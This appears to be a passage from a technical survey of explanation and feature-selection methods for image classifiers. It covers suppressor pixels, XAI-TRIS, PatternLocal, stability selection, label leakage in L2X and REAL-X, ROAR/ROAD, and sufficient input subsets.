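Deletion and permutation at least rank the object pixel well ahead of x₂. But removing x₂ still raises the error, even though x₂ shows no part of the object, so a rise in error doesn't establish that a pixel shows the object. Similarly, the lipstick classifier became much less accurate when Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced the eyes, but some of that loss could be because the network used the brightness around the eyes to correct for lighting. Training a new classifier on the eye pixels alone would help to separate the explanations, since it would perform at chance if those pixels only recorded lighting.

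Wilming and colleagues analyzed other popular methods using the same two pixels and found that most assign importance to the suppressor. These include LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs around one image, and integrated gradients, which adds up the classifier's slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one. They also include counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's decision. For a linear classifier, that change is proportional to the weights, so in this example it changes the background pixel slightly more than the object pixel. The methods that give x₂ zero importance all use the correlations in the training data. A method that uses only the model can't distinguish a negative weight that subtracts noise from one that counts evidence against the object.

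### Planted shapes in smooth noise

To study neural networks on images rather than a linear model on two pixels, Clark and colleagues built XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial image datasets in which the informative pixels are known. Each dataset has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, and each image contains one or two tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks. In the linear scenario, images of one class have a T near the top left, and images of the other have an L near the bottom right. The pixels of both shapes count as informative in every image, because a shape's absence indicates the class as well as its presence does. Other scenarios multiply the shapes into the noise instead of adding them, move and rotate them at random, or put both shapes in every image.

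The background is white noise, correlated noise or a greyscale photograph. White noise is independent at every pixel, so no pixel helps to cancel the noise in another. Correlated noise is heavily blurred white noise. The blurring makes nearby pixels alike, so the pixels around a shape become suppressors.

The accuracies suggest that classifiers use the blurred background. In the linear scenario with white noise, the shape's share of the mixture was 0.03, and the three types of classifier were right on 88% to 90% of test images. With correlated noise, the shape's share was only 0.02, but all three reached 99.9% or more. Higher accuracy on a weaker signal is what one would expect if the classifiers subtract noise that neighbouring pixels share.

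Clark and colleagues then scored maps from sixteen explanation methods in two main ways. The first score is the share of a map's total importance that falls on the correct pixels. In the linear scenario, the two shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels before their edges are slightly blurred, so a uniformly grey map would score about 0.125. The second score, the earth mover's distance, measures how far the importance would have to move across the image to match the answer key.

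In most cases the maps were worse with correlated noise than with white noise. The drop was clearest for the moving shapes, where more of the importance fell on the background. No method was best in every case, and two networks with similar accuracy could produce very different maps. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend activation patterns to neural networks, did well in the linear scenario but poorly in most of the others.

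The Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, beat nearly all the methods on the moving shapes in correlated noise, and again in the scenario with both shapes. The filter finds the tetromino without using the classifier, because a sharp shape stands out from a smooth background. A map that clearly shows the right object is therefore weak evidence about a classifier unless it also beats an edge filter run on the same image.

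The comparison between the two kinds of noise isn't entirely clean, because Clark and colleagues adjusted the signal strength until the classifiers were accurate enough. The moving shapes had a share of 0.575 in white noise and 0.375 in correlated noise, and fainter shapes might be harder to map for other reasons. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) later removed this difference in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* by holding the signal at 0.2 in the scenario with both shapes and gradually changing the background from white to correlated noise. Every method they compared got worse as the background changed, except their own, PatternLocal.

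### PatternLocal

PatternLocal computes an activation pattern for a single image. It first fits a linear model, usually with LIME, that approximates the classifier near that image. It then computes how each pixel covaries with the linear model's output across the training images, giving more weight to those that resemble the image.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate it with three inputs:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

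The label is the sign of s₁ × s₂, and x₃ is a suppressor that helps remove d from the other two inputs. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. Its slopes in x₁, x₂ and x₃ are s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂. For an image with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the slopes are −1, 1 and 2, so a gradient map shows the suppressor as twice as strong as either informative input. The covariance of x₃ with the stand-in's output is the variance of d times (w₁ − w₂ + w₃). The term in brackets is −1 − 1 + 2 = 0, so the covariance is zero. PatternLocal therefore gives −1, 1 and 0, up to a common factor.

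This derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but the method weights images by their similarity, which changes the covariances. Suppose d has a variance of 1 and the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around the image. The pattern is then −⅓, ⅓ and ⅓, and the suppressor gets as much credit as each of the other two. With a standard deviation of 10, its credit falls to about 2% of theirs. In the simulation by Gjølbye and colleagues, the suppressor's score was close to zero, which fits a wide neighbourhood. But widening the neighbourhood to reduce the suppressor's credit also makes the explanation less local.

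On XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods with a fully connected network, both when the two shapes appeared together and when they moved. With moving shapes in correlated noise, the edge filters were as good or better. Every method with adjustable settings had up to 200 trials to find the settings that best matched known answers on a separate set of images. PatternLocal had four such settings, LIME had one, and plain gradients had none. The margins would probably be smaller on real photographs, where there are no known answers to tune against.

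The second test used 7,500 brain scans of 128 by 128 pixels with three to five artificial lesions each. The classifier, a convolutional network, had to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. PatternLocal and LIME scored patches of neighbouring pixels instead of single pixels, because there were far fewer training images than pixels. Lower is better in every column:

| Method | Distance, whole map | Share outside lesions, whole map | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Share outside lesions, scores above 0.9 |
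|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Plain gradients | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

Over the whole map, PatternLocal did worse than everything except LIME. It did best only after Gjølbye and colleagues dropped all scores below 0.9, and then only on distance. Integrated gradients still placed a larger share of its importance inside the lesions, though this varied greatly from scan to scan. Even in its best case, 83% of PatternLocal's remaining importance lay outside the lesions. The results on planted shapes are good evidence that using the training data reduces the importance assigned to suppressors, but the scans are weak evidence that the method gives a readable picture of a medical concept.

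PatternLocal also needs images that line up, since it compares the same position across the training set. Gjølbye and colleagues expect this alignment in standard medical views but not in ordinary photographs.

### What should "important" mean?

XAI-TRIS counts importance on a suppressor pixel as an error, even though the classifier may use that pixel. Whether it is an error depends on the purpose of the importance map, which researchers disagree about.

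Haufe and colleagues want maps to have the statistical association property, meaning that a feature gets importance only if it is statistically associated with the label. They argue that people already read maps this way. A doctor who sees a bright patch on a scan takes it for a sign of disease, and a biologist who sees a highlighted gene plans an experiment around it. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading, and a map that highlights age will wrongly suggest that age is a risk factor. The same ambiguity affects audits for discrimination, because a model may give weight to a person's sex to remove its influence from other inputs.

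In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue instead that the right answer depends on the application, and that for most uses a map should describe the model itself. For example, an applicant who is refused a loan wants to know what to change, so the explanation should credit the inputs that the bank's model uses. They tested this with Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs by averaging each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. One version credits only inputs that the model uses, and the other also credits inputs correlated with those. Changing applicants' data in the order given by the first version's ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than following the second's. The paper doesn't discuss suppressors, but its rule for explaining a model would credit one whenever the model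 gives it weight.

Their alternative, which is to be true to the data, doesn't satisfy Haufe and colleagues either. In one experiment, it assigned importance to body mass index even though the model had never received that feature. Wilming and colleagues also show that the version that accounts for correlations still assigns importance to the suppressor in the two-pixel example.

*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) describes a similar split between a scientist, who studies nature through a model, and an engineer, who studies the model. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, go further and define several separate meanings of "irrelevant", none of which they treat as the correct one. Applied to the object pixel and the background pixel, their definitions give these answers:

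| Meaning of "relevant" | x₁ (object) | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| The pixel alone carries information about the label | Yes | No |
| The pixel adds information to what the other one gives | Yes | Yes |
| The classifier's output changes if only this pixel changes | Yes | Yes |
| The lowest achievable error is higher without the pixel | Yes | Yes |
| Changing the pixel changes whether the object is there | No | No |

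Much of the disagreement arises because people imagine different changes. Editing only the background pixel changes the classifier's output. If the lighting in the room changes, the values of both pixels change together, and in the simplest version of the example the output stays the same. The first case matters to an engineer worried about photographs with replaced backgrounds, and the second to a reader asking whether the classifier responds to lighting.

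Which meaning applies to a picture of selected pixels depends on the claim being made. "The method has found the glasses" is a claim about a concept, so the pixels must be associated with glasses, as Haufe and colleagues' condition requires. "The classifier depends on this area" is a claim about a model, and hiding the suppressors would make the picture less accurate. Showing a weight map or AGOP map next to the difference between the class averages serves both purposes. Pixels that are bright in the first and dark in the second may be suppressors. Raskutti and colleagues also advise against benchmarking methods against each other unless they target the same meaning. By that standard, a method that scores low on XAI-TRIS is a poor guide to association but may still describe the classifier correctly.

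### A pixel left out may be as good as its neighbour

Suppose pixels 406 and 407 have the same brightness in every image. A linear model's prediction then depends only on the sum of their weights, and so does the error. If the best sum is 0.8, the lasso's penalty is also the same for every way of dividing it between two weights that are not negative:

| Weight on 406 | Weight on 407 | Lasso penalty (sum of sizes) | Sum of squares |
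|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

Nothing in the data favours one row over another, so the result depends on the software. A common algorithm adjusts one weight at a time. If it starts with pixel 406, it gives that pixel the whole 0.8 and leaves 407 at zero. The mask then shows a white square at 406 and background at 407, and with the pixels in reverse order it would show the opposite. This difference comes from the order of the columns, so it doesn't show that the right-hand edge of a stroke is unimportant.

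Neighbouring pixels in real images are rarely identical, but they are often so similar that chance differences in the training sample determine which one is chosen. The elastic net reduces this problem by adding a penalty on the squared weights (the last column of the table), which is lowest when the weight is split evenly. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect in genes. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The lasso tended to pick a few genes from each correlated group. The elastic net and the Shapley values that follow correlations spread the credit over the group, and their rankings recovered more of the 40.

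Good accuracy does not show whether the choice of a pixel was arbitrary. In the 50-pixel comparison by Yasuda and colleagues, each method's accuracy on MNIST had a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points over five runs. These figures would look the same if a method had switched between two nearly identical pixels from one run to the next.

### Repeating the selection

An experimenter can test how arbitrary a mask is by repeating the selection with different random seeds or different data and comparing the results. A new seed changes a network's starting weights and any noise during training but keeps the data. A resample changes the data, for example by drawing a random half of the images. Lasso software usually involves no randomness, so it returns the same mask for every seed. The mask then looks stable, but a different half of the images might reverse the choice between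 pixels 406 and 407.

A selection-frequency map shows the share of runs in which each pixel was selected. If every run selects 20 pixels, the shares add up to 20. The map is more informative than a plot of all pixels selected in any run, because that plot marks a pixel selected once the same way as one selected every time.

A pixel can be selected in 50% of the runs for two reasons. It may be nearly identical to another pixel, with each run selecting just one of the two, or it may be a weak pixel that passes the cut-off only in some runs. Counting how often two pixels are selected together distinguishes these cases. Two such near-copies almost never appear in the same run, whereas two weak pixels selected independently appear together in about a quarter of the runs.

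Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, turns frequencies into a rule. It repeats the selection on random halves of the data and keeps the features whose frequency is at least some threshold π. If each run selects q of d features on average, the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)d)

For 20 of 784 pixels and a threshold of 0.9, this is 400/(0.8 × 784), or about 0.6 false pixels. With a threshold of 0.6, it is about 2.6. The guarantee assumes that all irrelevant features are equally likely to be selected. That is doubtful for images, where an irrelevant pixel next to a stroke is more likely to be selected than one in the corner. A suppressor doesn't count as false here either, since the best linear model gives it a weight.

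The rule can also remove both pixels in a pair of near-copies. If each run selects either 406 or 407, about equally often, each has a frequency of about 0.5, and a threshold of 0.6 removes both. The final mask then has a hole even though every run selected a pixel there. Counting how often a run selects any pixel within a small neighbourhood, such as 3 by 3 pixels, avoids this.

A stability index sums up the agreement between masks in one number. Ludmila Kuncheva proposed a widely used one in 2007. For two masks that each select k of d pixels and share r of them, it is

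(r − k²/d) / (k − k²/d)

The term k²/d is the overlap expected by chance. The index is 1 for identical masks and about 0 for unrelated ones. If two masks of 50 MNIST pixels have 25 pixels in common, their index is (25 − 3.2)/(50 − 3.2), or 0.47. Counting only the central 400 pixels in d lowers the index to 0.43.

The index ignores where the unshared pixels are. A mask of scattered pixels and a copy shifted one column to the right may share no pixels and score −0.07, although they look the same to a person. The earth mover's distance from XAI-TRIS handles this better. The shift moves every pixel by one position, and the largest possible distance on the grid is about 38, so the masks differ by only 0.026. A low index and a small distance mean that the area is stable and the exact pixels are interchangeable, so a reader can trust the rough location but not the fine outline.

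Selecting a pixel consistently doesn't rule out that it is a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues point out that a suppressor's relation to the other inputs is often stable, so a method can highlight it in every run, which may convince people that it carries information about the label. As Raskutti and colleagues put it, a result can be stable and still target the wrong notion of relevance.

### Pixels that matter only together

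Two copies of a pixel are each dispensable as long as the other remains. The opposite case is a pair in which neither pixel is of any use alone. Suppose each of two pixels has ink in half of the images, and the label is 1 if exactly one of them has ink. Logicians call this rule XOR, for "exclusive or":

| Pixel A | Pixel B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

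Pixels A and B each have ink in half of the images with each label. A classifier that uses only one of them is right 50% of the time, and a classifier that uses both is always right. The average images of the two classes are identical, so a map of their difference is blank. Each pixel has zero covariance with the label, so filter methods that rank pixels one at a time reject both, and the lasso gains nothing by keeping either. A method that adds one pixel per round gains nothing by starting with A or B, but if it happened to choose one, adding the other would help a great deal.

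Methods that examine a trained network can do better. One function that follows the XOR rule is A + B − 2AB. Its slope with respect to A is 1 when B is 0 and −1 when B is 1. An AGOP map squares the slopes, so it would show both pixels equally bright. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) likewise sets the correct importance at 0.5 for each input of an XOR rule, because the prediction needs both. Scores from deleting pixels are harder to interpret because they don't add up. Accuracy falls by 50 points whether A, B or both are deleted. If two pixels are identical, deleting either one has no effect, but deleting both removes all the accuracy they provided. A map with one score per pixel can't represent either pattern.

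XOR is also a problem for the condition that Haufe and colleagues propose. They state it for single features, and neither A nor B alone is associated with the label, so a method that assigns importance to either one violates the condition. PatternLocal assigns importance to x₁ and x₂ in its own three-input example, although each is independent of the label. The condition works for suppressors but would need to cover groups of pixels to handle joint effects.

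In the XOR scenario of XAI-TRIS, every image contains a T and an L, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two shapes match in this way. Both types of neural network classified at least 99.9% of test images correctly. Clark and colleagues count the pixels of both shapes as correct because they built the label from both. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which tend to recover complete shapes, did best in this scenario.

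Even a perfect mask for this task would mislead readers, who would see a T and an L and take those shapes to be the concepts. Both shapes are in every image, so their presence does not help predict the class. The concept is whether their brightness matches, which a mask cannot show. Splitting the images by the brightness of the T makes it visible. Among the images with a bright T, the average image of one class has a bright L and the average of the other has a dark L.

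## What changes when pixels are selected separately for each image?

Unlike a fixed mask, per-image selection doesn't need objects to appear in the same place in every image. If a frog is on the left of one photograph and on the right of another, a method can select the left of the first and the right of the second. But because the mask then depends on the image, the mask itself can reveal the label.

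### A selector and a predictor

Jianbo Chen and his co-authors introduced a per-image method called L2X in 2018, and Jinsung Yoon and his co-authors introduced another, INVASE, at about the same time. Both use two neural networks. The selector takes the whole image and outputs a mask. The predictor receives only the masked image and predicts the label. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the goal of both methods in one form. Training adjusts the two networks together to maximise

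E[ log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s) ]

Here s is the mask that the selector draws for image x, m(x, s) is the masked image, and q is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct label y. The penalty R(s) grows with the number of selected pixels, and λ sets its weight.

In INVASE, the selector outputs a probability for every pixel, and a separate random draw decides whether to keep each one. L2X uses a fixed number k, set by the user, instead of a penalty per pixel. It makes k draws with the same noisy, temperature-controlled weights as the concrete autoencoder, except that the selector computes new scores for each image.

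Once trained, the selector produces a mask in a single pass. This is much faster than LIME, which has to run the classifier many times for each image.

### How a position can give away the label

Suppose the selector has learned to recognise digits. It could select pixel 0 for every "0", pixel 1 for every "1", and so on. These ten pixels are in the top row, where MNIST images are black, so their brightness doesn't help identify the digit. But the predictor can learn which position stands for which digit. It would then be as accurate as the selector while using only one pixel per image. Penalising the number of selected pixels favours this solution.

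A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits of information. The position of one selected pixel out of 784 can therefore carry up to 9.6 bits, more than the 3.3 needed to identify one of ten classes. A mask of 20 pixels can carry about 131 bits if it is chosen separately for each image, but none if it is the same for every image.

The code works only if the predictor can distinguish a selected black pixel from a dropped one. It can do this if dropped pixels have a special marker or if black is not zero on the brightness scale.

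Jethani and colleagues found such a code in practice. They trained L2X on MNIST to select one pixel per image (k = 1), and it classified 96.0% of the test images correctly from that pixel alone. The same kind of predictor reached 97.8% with all 784 pixels.

They also proved that the objective rewards this behaviour. If the image fully determines the label, there are no more classes than pixels, and every extra pixel is penalised, then the best solution selects at most one pixel per image. The selector classifies the image and encodes the class in the position of the selected pixel, or as an empty mask for one of the classes. A related result covers uncertain labels, where each possible mask can represent a list of class probabilities.

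Better training therefore makes the problem worse. The problem was less severe for INVASE on MNIST, apparently because it optimised poorly with so many pixels and selected mostly the same ones for every digit.

### EVAL-X and REAL-X

Jethani and colleagues propose a test, EVAL-X, that prevents a classifier from learning the code. They train a separate classifier on images in which they mask each pixel with probability one half. These masks don't depend on the label, so the classifier can learn only from the pixel values. They then give it the pixels selected by the method under test, and its accuracy shows how much the values of those pixels reveal about the label.

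REAL-X uses the same idea to select pixels. Its predictor trains only on random masks, while its selector learns to choose a few pixels from which that predictor can identify the label. Because the predictor never trains on the selector's masks, it can't learn to infer the label from which pixels the selector chose. For comparison, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation as REAL-X but trains both networks together.

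For each method, they used the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of a model that used every pixel:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The 11.4% for L2X is what a classifier would get by always answering "1", the most common digit in the test images. Nearly all of the original 96% therefore came from the position. The column doesn't rank the methods fairly, though, because they selected different numbers of pixels, and no method could score well under EVAL-X with only one.

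EVAL-X also has a weakness with very small masks. Its training masks keep each of the 784 pixels with probability one half, so almost all of them keep between 350 and 434 pixels. A mask that keeps one pixel, or even 50, is unlike anything the classifier saw in training, and this unfamiliarity could account for part of the drop in accuracy. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained for each subset of features and found similar performance, but this check is feasible only for a small number of subsets.

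Another test used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The methods selected blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. Under EVAL-X, the accuracy of L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0% and that of BASE-X from 74.3% to 51.7%, both close to guessing. REAL-X did better than both.

Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected areas contained enough information for a diagnosis. With 1 as the best rank, the averages were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. REAL-X tended to mark the margins of the heart, which doctors use to judge its size. The rankings are good evidence that REAL-X's pictures make medical sense, but a radiologist can't tell from a picture whether the choice of areas also encoded the label.

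### Why retraining can miss the problem

Retraining is a common way to check importance maps, and Sara Hooker and her co-authors made it into a standard test called ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019. The experimenter removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, fills the gaps with a fixed value, and trains a new classifier. A large fall in accuracy counts as evidence that the map found the important pixels. Retraining helps because the original classifier never saw images with gaps, but the new classifier can learn to use the shape of the gaps to predict the class.

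Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of an image in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. A good map marks the object, so the experimenter removes it. This leaves a gap on the same side, so the new classifier can still answer correctly. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

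They describe the effect with an identity from information theory:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the image after filling. The left side is the information the new classifier can use. The first term on the right comes from the remaining pixel values and the second from the mask. The last term is zero if the mask can be determined from the filled image, as it can with a fixed filler value. In the left-or-right example, the remaining pixels contribute 0 bits and the mask 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy.

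The effect is large on photographs too. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only masks from common importance methods, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the gaps harder to see. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. Direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and diagonal ones 1/12 each. If several neighbouring pixels are missing, the method solves for all of them together. With these replacements, retraining made little difference to the ranking of importance methods, so they skip it, which cuts computing time by about 99%.

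ROAD also made the results more consistent. A good importance method should do well both when the most important pixels are removed first and when the least important ones are. The correlation between the rankings from these two tests was −0.01 with a fixed filler and 0.61 with the new filler.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that post-processing an attribution map still changes its ROAD score, even when the processing uses no new information about the classifier. Researchers still use ROAD as a safeguard, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

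### Selections that depend on hidden pixels

The one-pixel code is easy to recognise because the selected pixel is irrelevant. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding more generally. A selection encodes if knowing which pixels the method chose helps to predict the label even when the values of those pixels are already known. A selection can therefore encode even if every pixel in it is relevant.

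One demonstration uses images made of four patches. The left side is red or blue, and the right side has one photograph at the top and another at the bottom, each showing a cat or a dog. The label is the top animal if the colour is blue and the bottom animal if it is red. A method that always selects the animal that determines the label, but never the colour, seems sensible.

Suppose such a method selects the top patch, which shows a dog. Without knowing the colour, the label is "dog" with a probability of 75%, because the top patch determines the label half of the time and the other animal is a dog in half of the remaining cases. But the method selects the top patch only when the colour is blue, so the label is certainly "dog". The choice of patch conveys the colour, but the selected pixels don't show it, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the colour doesn't matter.

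Jethani and colleagues had already proved that jointly trained methods tend to omit features like this, which determine what other features matter. On three artificial datasets, L2X selected the determining feature for 24% to 62% of examples and INVASE for 38% to 47%, while REAL-X always selected it. However, when Puli and colleagues ran REAL-X on the cat-and-dog images and limited it to one patch, it always selected the animal and omitted the colour. Its predictor can't learn a code, but its selector still receives the colour as input and can use it to pick the more useful patch.

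Puli and colleagues add a penalty to EVAL-X for the extra information in the selection, and call the result STRIPE-X. Guessing at random scores −0.69 under EVAL-X, and a STRIPE-X score below that is a sign of encoding. Higher is better in every column:

| Selected patches | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that counts | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
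| Always the animal at the bottom | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that counts | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch whose position stands for the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

ROAR gives the selection without the colour the same score as the best one. EVAL-X scores it lower than the best one, but still higher than the fixed patch, which is not an encoding selection. Only STRIPE-X ranks both encoding selections last. It uses trained models to estimate the extra information, so poor estimates can still make its ranking wrong.

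*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that people can also deliberately construct selections that pass EVAL-X in text classification. With access to the evaluating model, the researchers chose ten words or word fragments from each film review to encode a prediction. The selections reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, above the level that was supposed to expose encoding.

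Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, instead look for a selection method that cannot encode anything. They prove that a method is free of leakage exactly when the chance of selecting a given set of pixels depends only on the values of those pixels. The one-pixel code fails this condition because changing the hidden part of an image from a 7 to a 1 would change which pixel the method selects.

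One test of existing methods used ten yes-or-no features and compared each method's accuracy with the best possible without leakage for the number of features selected. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all exceeded that limit, so all three must leak. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the label depended on all ten.

SUWR selects pixels in steps. It makes its first choice without any information about the image. It then uses the values of the pixels selected so far to decide whether to stop or which pixels to add, and it never removes one. A pixel's value therefore can't influence the selection until that pixel has been selected.

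Under this guarantee, the first selected patch comes from the same random draw for every image, so its position carries no information about the image. The positions of later patches depend on what the earlier ones contained. If any pixel value can occur together with any other, a leak-free method that selects only one pixel must choose it without using any information from the image, so selecting one pixel per image has no advantage over a fixed mask.

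On MNIST, SUWR was more accurate than the concrete autoencoder, but the difference became marginal with more than 30 pixels. Per-image selection helped more on Fashion-MNIST, where the methods selected patches of 3 by 3 pixels. SUWR did better with six patches than the concrete autoencoder with ten. It recognised one pair of trousers from two patches, and a bag from three patches on its edges and an empty one above it. The empty patch is useful because other kinds of clothing would have fabric there.

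### Sufficient input subsets

Another approach needs neither a selector network nor a new predictor. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, start from a trained classifier and search each image for a sufficient input subset. This is a minimal set of pixels S for which

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where f_c is the classifier's confidence in class c, x_S is the image with every pixel outside S masked, and τ is a chosen threshold such as 0.99. The filler is the average value over all images. The search uses backward selection:

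1. Start with the full image and the class that the classifier predicts for it.
2. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and record the classifier's confidence.
3. Permanently mask the pixel whose removal reduces the confidence least.
4. Repeat until no pixels remain, keeping a record of the order.
5. Restore the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold.

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions, so this takes 1,024 + 1,023 + … + 1 = 524,800 runs of the classifier. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Carter and colleagues developed a faster version that uses gradients to rank all the pixels at once and masks many per step.

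The classifier was trained only on full images, so it can't have learned a code from the masks. But the search tries hundreds of thousands of masked images and always keeps the one the classifier is most confident about, which can produce pixel subsets that suit the quirks of that particular network.

### What 5% of the pixels can show

Carter and colleagues kept the last 5% of pixels in this order, about 51 per CIFAR-10 image, and blanked out the rest. They tested three kinds of convolutional network, with designs from 2014 to 2016. They also trained new networks on the 5% subsets and on randomly chosen pixels:

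| Network | Full images | Same network, 5% subsets | New networks trained on 5% subsets | New networks trained on a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The original networks were on average slightly more confident about the subsets than about the full images. People found the subsets much harder to classify. Four participants classified 100 images that the networks had got right, first with 5% of the pixels, then with 30% and 50%. At 5%, their average accuracy was 19.2%, compared with 10% for guessing and roughly 94% for people who see full CIFAR-10 images. Carter and colleagues suggest that colours such as the blue of a sky explain why the participants did better than chance.

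Overinterpretation occurs when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. On ImageNet, one network needed an average of 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and those pixels often lay outside the object. The pixels selected for a pizza marked the plate and the table, those for a giant panda included bamboo, and those for a traffic light were in the sky.

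The subsets transfer poorly to other networks, however. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, which differed only in its training run, got 25.8% on the same subsets. The other two designs reached 29.2% and 27.5%. The second ResNet18 did little better than the four participants, although it classified full images about as well as the first. Much of people's failure to recognise the subsets could therefore come from a search that adapts the pixels to a single network, so the failure doesn't by itself show that networks recognise images differently from people.

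Carter and colleagues found that new networks learned to classify the 5% pixel subsets almost perfectly, even when the subsets came from a network with a different design. They conclude that the subsets contain real patterns that generalise to test images.

But retraining has the same weakness here as in ROAR. The first network's prediction determines which pixels stay, so a new network could recover that prediction from their arrangement. This would also explain why the new networks are about as accurate as the original ones, and why the design doesn't matter. It is a serious possibility, because Rong and colleagues reached 80% accuracy from masks alone. Training a network on the positions of the pixels in the 5% subsets, without their colours, would show how much of the result depends on the arrangement.

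A heatmap of where the subsets lie also needs careful reading, because an image can have many sufficient subsets and the search method determines which one the reader sees. For ResNet20, many of the selected pixels were along the bottom border, which Carter and colleagues traced to how their program broke ties between equally unimportant pixels. The faster search gave a different heatmap for CIFAR-10, with more pixels at the edges, though the subsets from both searches are sufficient.

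Later tests on newer networks had mixed results. An appendix to *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) applies the gradient-based search to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. For four random images and five random labels, such as "shovel" and "iguana", the search always found a subset of pixels that the network assigned to the chosen label with more than 90% confidence. If a photograph contains a sufficient subset for almost any label, finding one for the correct label doesn't explain why the network assigned that label. Four images are a small sample, but they are enough to show that a subset's sufficiency alone is weak evidence of what the network relied on.

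*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compares the pixels that 15 ImageNet classifiers, some with around a billion parameters, need to classify each image. A set of pixels counts as sufficient if the network still ranks the same class first when the rest are masked, however low its confidence. The search masks large blocks first, then divides the useful ones into smaller blocks. The average size of a sufficient set ranged from 5% of the image for one ConvNeXt network to 25% for one of the older Inception networks. For a picture of a seashell, most of the networks relied on the upper part of the shell, but one used a completely different area.

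These sets seem less strange than the earlier ones. In previous tests of the same search, the sets nearly always lay within the object or overlapped it. This could be due to the newer networks or to starting with large blocks, which favours connected areas over scattered pixels.

The two studies also report opposite results for misclassified images. Carter and colleagues found smaller sufficient subsets for these images than for correctly classified ones, while Kelly and colleagues found larger ones for all 15 networks. The studies define "sufficient" differently, so subset size is not a reliable sign that a particular prediction is wrong.

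### Whole regions instead of pixels

Carter and colleagues argue against making selections look more sensible. If a classifier relies on meaningless pixels, an accurate method should show those pixels. A method biased toward shapes people expect could mislead them into thinking the classifier works as intended.

In *From Pixels to Perception*, Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) argue that single pixels are the wrong unit for people to look at. As evidence, they report that a CIFAR-10 classifier given only 20% of the pixels, in a fixed and evenly spaced grid, was 94.6% accurate, compared with 95.8% for full images. The grid removes most of the pixels but keeps most of the image's content, so a method can select few pixels without helping a reader see what matters.

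Their method, P2P, selects whole regions. It works as follows:

1. A standard algorithm divides the image into about 100 regions of similar neighbouring pixels, whose borders tend to follow visible edges.
2. A selector network gives each region a probability, and the method keeps or drops the region as a whole.
3. A classifier receives the kept regions, with everything else set to zero.
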